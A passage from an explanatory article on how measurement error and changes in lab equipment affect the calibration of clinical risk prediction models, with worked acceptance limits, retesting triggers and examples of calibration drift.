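| Largest tumour diameter → mean diameter | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Calibration worsened more than discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. The changes mattered most when the input was strongly related to the outcome or when its two versions agreed poorly. Switching test kits could still cause a serious problem, even though it appears harmless in the table, because the pregnancy data came from only 75 patients and the 95% interval for the calibration slope runs from 0.48 to 1.78.

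None of these models was a deep network, and Luijken and colleagues leave more flexible models to future research. If a network's predicted risk rises or falls steeply with its input, the same change in measurement could shift its prediction more. Luijken and colleagues prefer to make the measurements themselves consistent across settings, because statistical corrections for measurement error can make the mismatch between settings worse.

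A constant shift is especially easy to miss. In the 2019 simulations, as reprinted in Luijken (2022), *The impact of epidemiologic methods on findings in studies of causal effects*, raising every reading by a quarter of the true values' SD made the logits too high by 0.08 to 0.22 on average but did not change the AUROC.

Using a model can change the measurements it relies on. Luijken suggests that once doctors know an input matters, they may measure it more carefully in patients they already suspect of having the disease. When simulated readings became more precise only in patients with the outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.73, but the calibration slope moved to 1.29. A hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have seen an improvement and missed the miscalibration.

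### Acceptance limits and retesting

Published rules describe what to examine but let developers set the numerical limits. The 2024 text of the EU AI Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but doesn't define a minimum level of resilience. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses how manufacturers can monitor performance when input data change.

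The checklist by Carobene and colleagues is more specific about laboratory data. It recommends that developers report each test's method, unit, instrument, and analytical and biological variation, and that they keep simulated noise out of external validation data. To simulate error at a single time point, it recommends using analytical variation, with biological variation used only for changes over time. This suits outcomes that depend on the value at that moment, but for a ten-year risk it would make the model look too stable.

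A hospital can derive its own limit on the noise in the logit from the rate of false alerts it will tolerate. No limit can prevent flips for patients right at the alarm threshold, so it makes sense to base the limit on patients clearly below it. Suppose the alarm goes off at a predicted risk of 20%, and the hospital accepts a false alert in at most 1% of measurements for patients with a true risk of 10%. These patients are 0.81 logits below the threshold, and a Gaussian error exceeds 2.33 SDs 1% of the time. The noise in the logit can therefore have an SD of at most 0.81/2.33 = 0.35. The shallow model's SD of 0.20 is within this limit, but the steep model's SD of 0.75 exceeds it.

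Systematic error needs a separate limit. If a predicted 20% should mean a real risk between 17% and 23%, the logit may shift by at most about 0.18. At 1.9 logits per mg/dL, the slope in the opening example, this allows a constant creatinine error of 0.09 mg/dL. US rules let a laboratory's creatinine result deviate by up to 0.2 mg/dL, so a laboratory could pass its official test even if its error exceeded this limit. A third limit should set the smallest acceptable rise in the logit when a patient really deteriorates. The hospital should set all three limits before testing and apply them to each patient group separately.

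| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New analyser, test kit or bedside device | Measure the same samples or patients with both versions, then rerun the model |
| New hospital | Noise estimates, input checks and calibration |
| Retrained network | The whole perturbation test, because networks from the same program can react differently |
| More missing, rejected or indeterminate cases | Input checks first, then calibration |
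| No known change | Calibration at fixed intervals, such as once a year |

Testing 40 samples on both the old and new analysers may be enough to find a systematic difference between them. If each analyser has an analytical CV of 2.5%, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.6%. The developer can then apply this difference to last year's results and count how many recommendations change.

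Checking a model against patient outcomes takes much longer than checking its inputs. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, which means 2,000 to 4,000 patients if 5% develop kidney injury. If a ward produces 200 creatinine results a day with an SD of 0.5 mg/dL, a shift of 0.1 mg/dL is almost three times the standard error of the daily average. Such a shift should be visible within days, although a change in the kind of patients admitted could move the average in the same way.

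Users of a model still have to check outcomes, because calibration can drift even when the equipment stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths after heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start of an 11-year period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. The model's AUROC did not decline systematically over the period.
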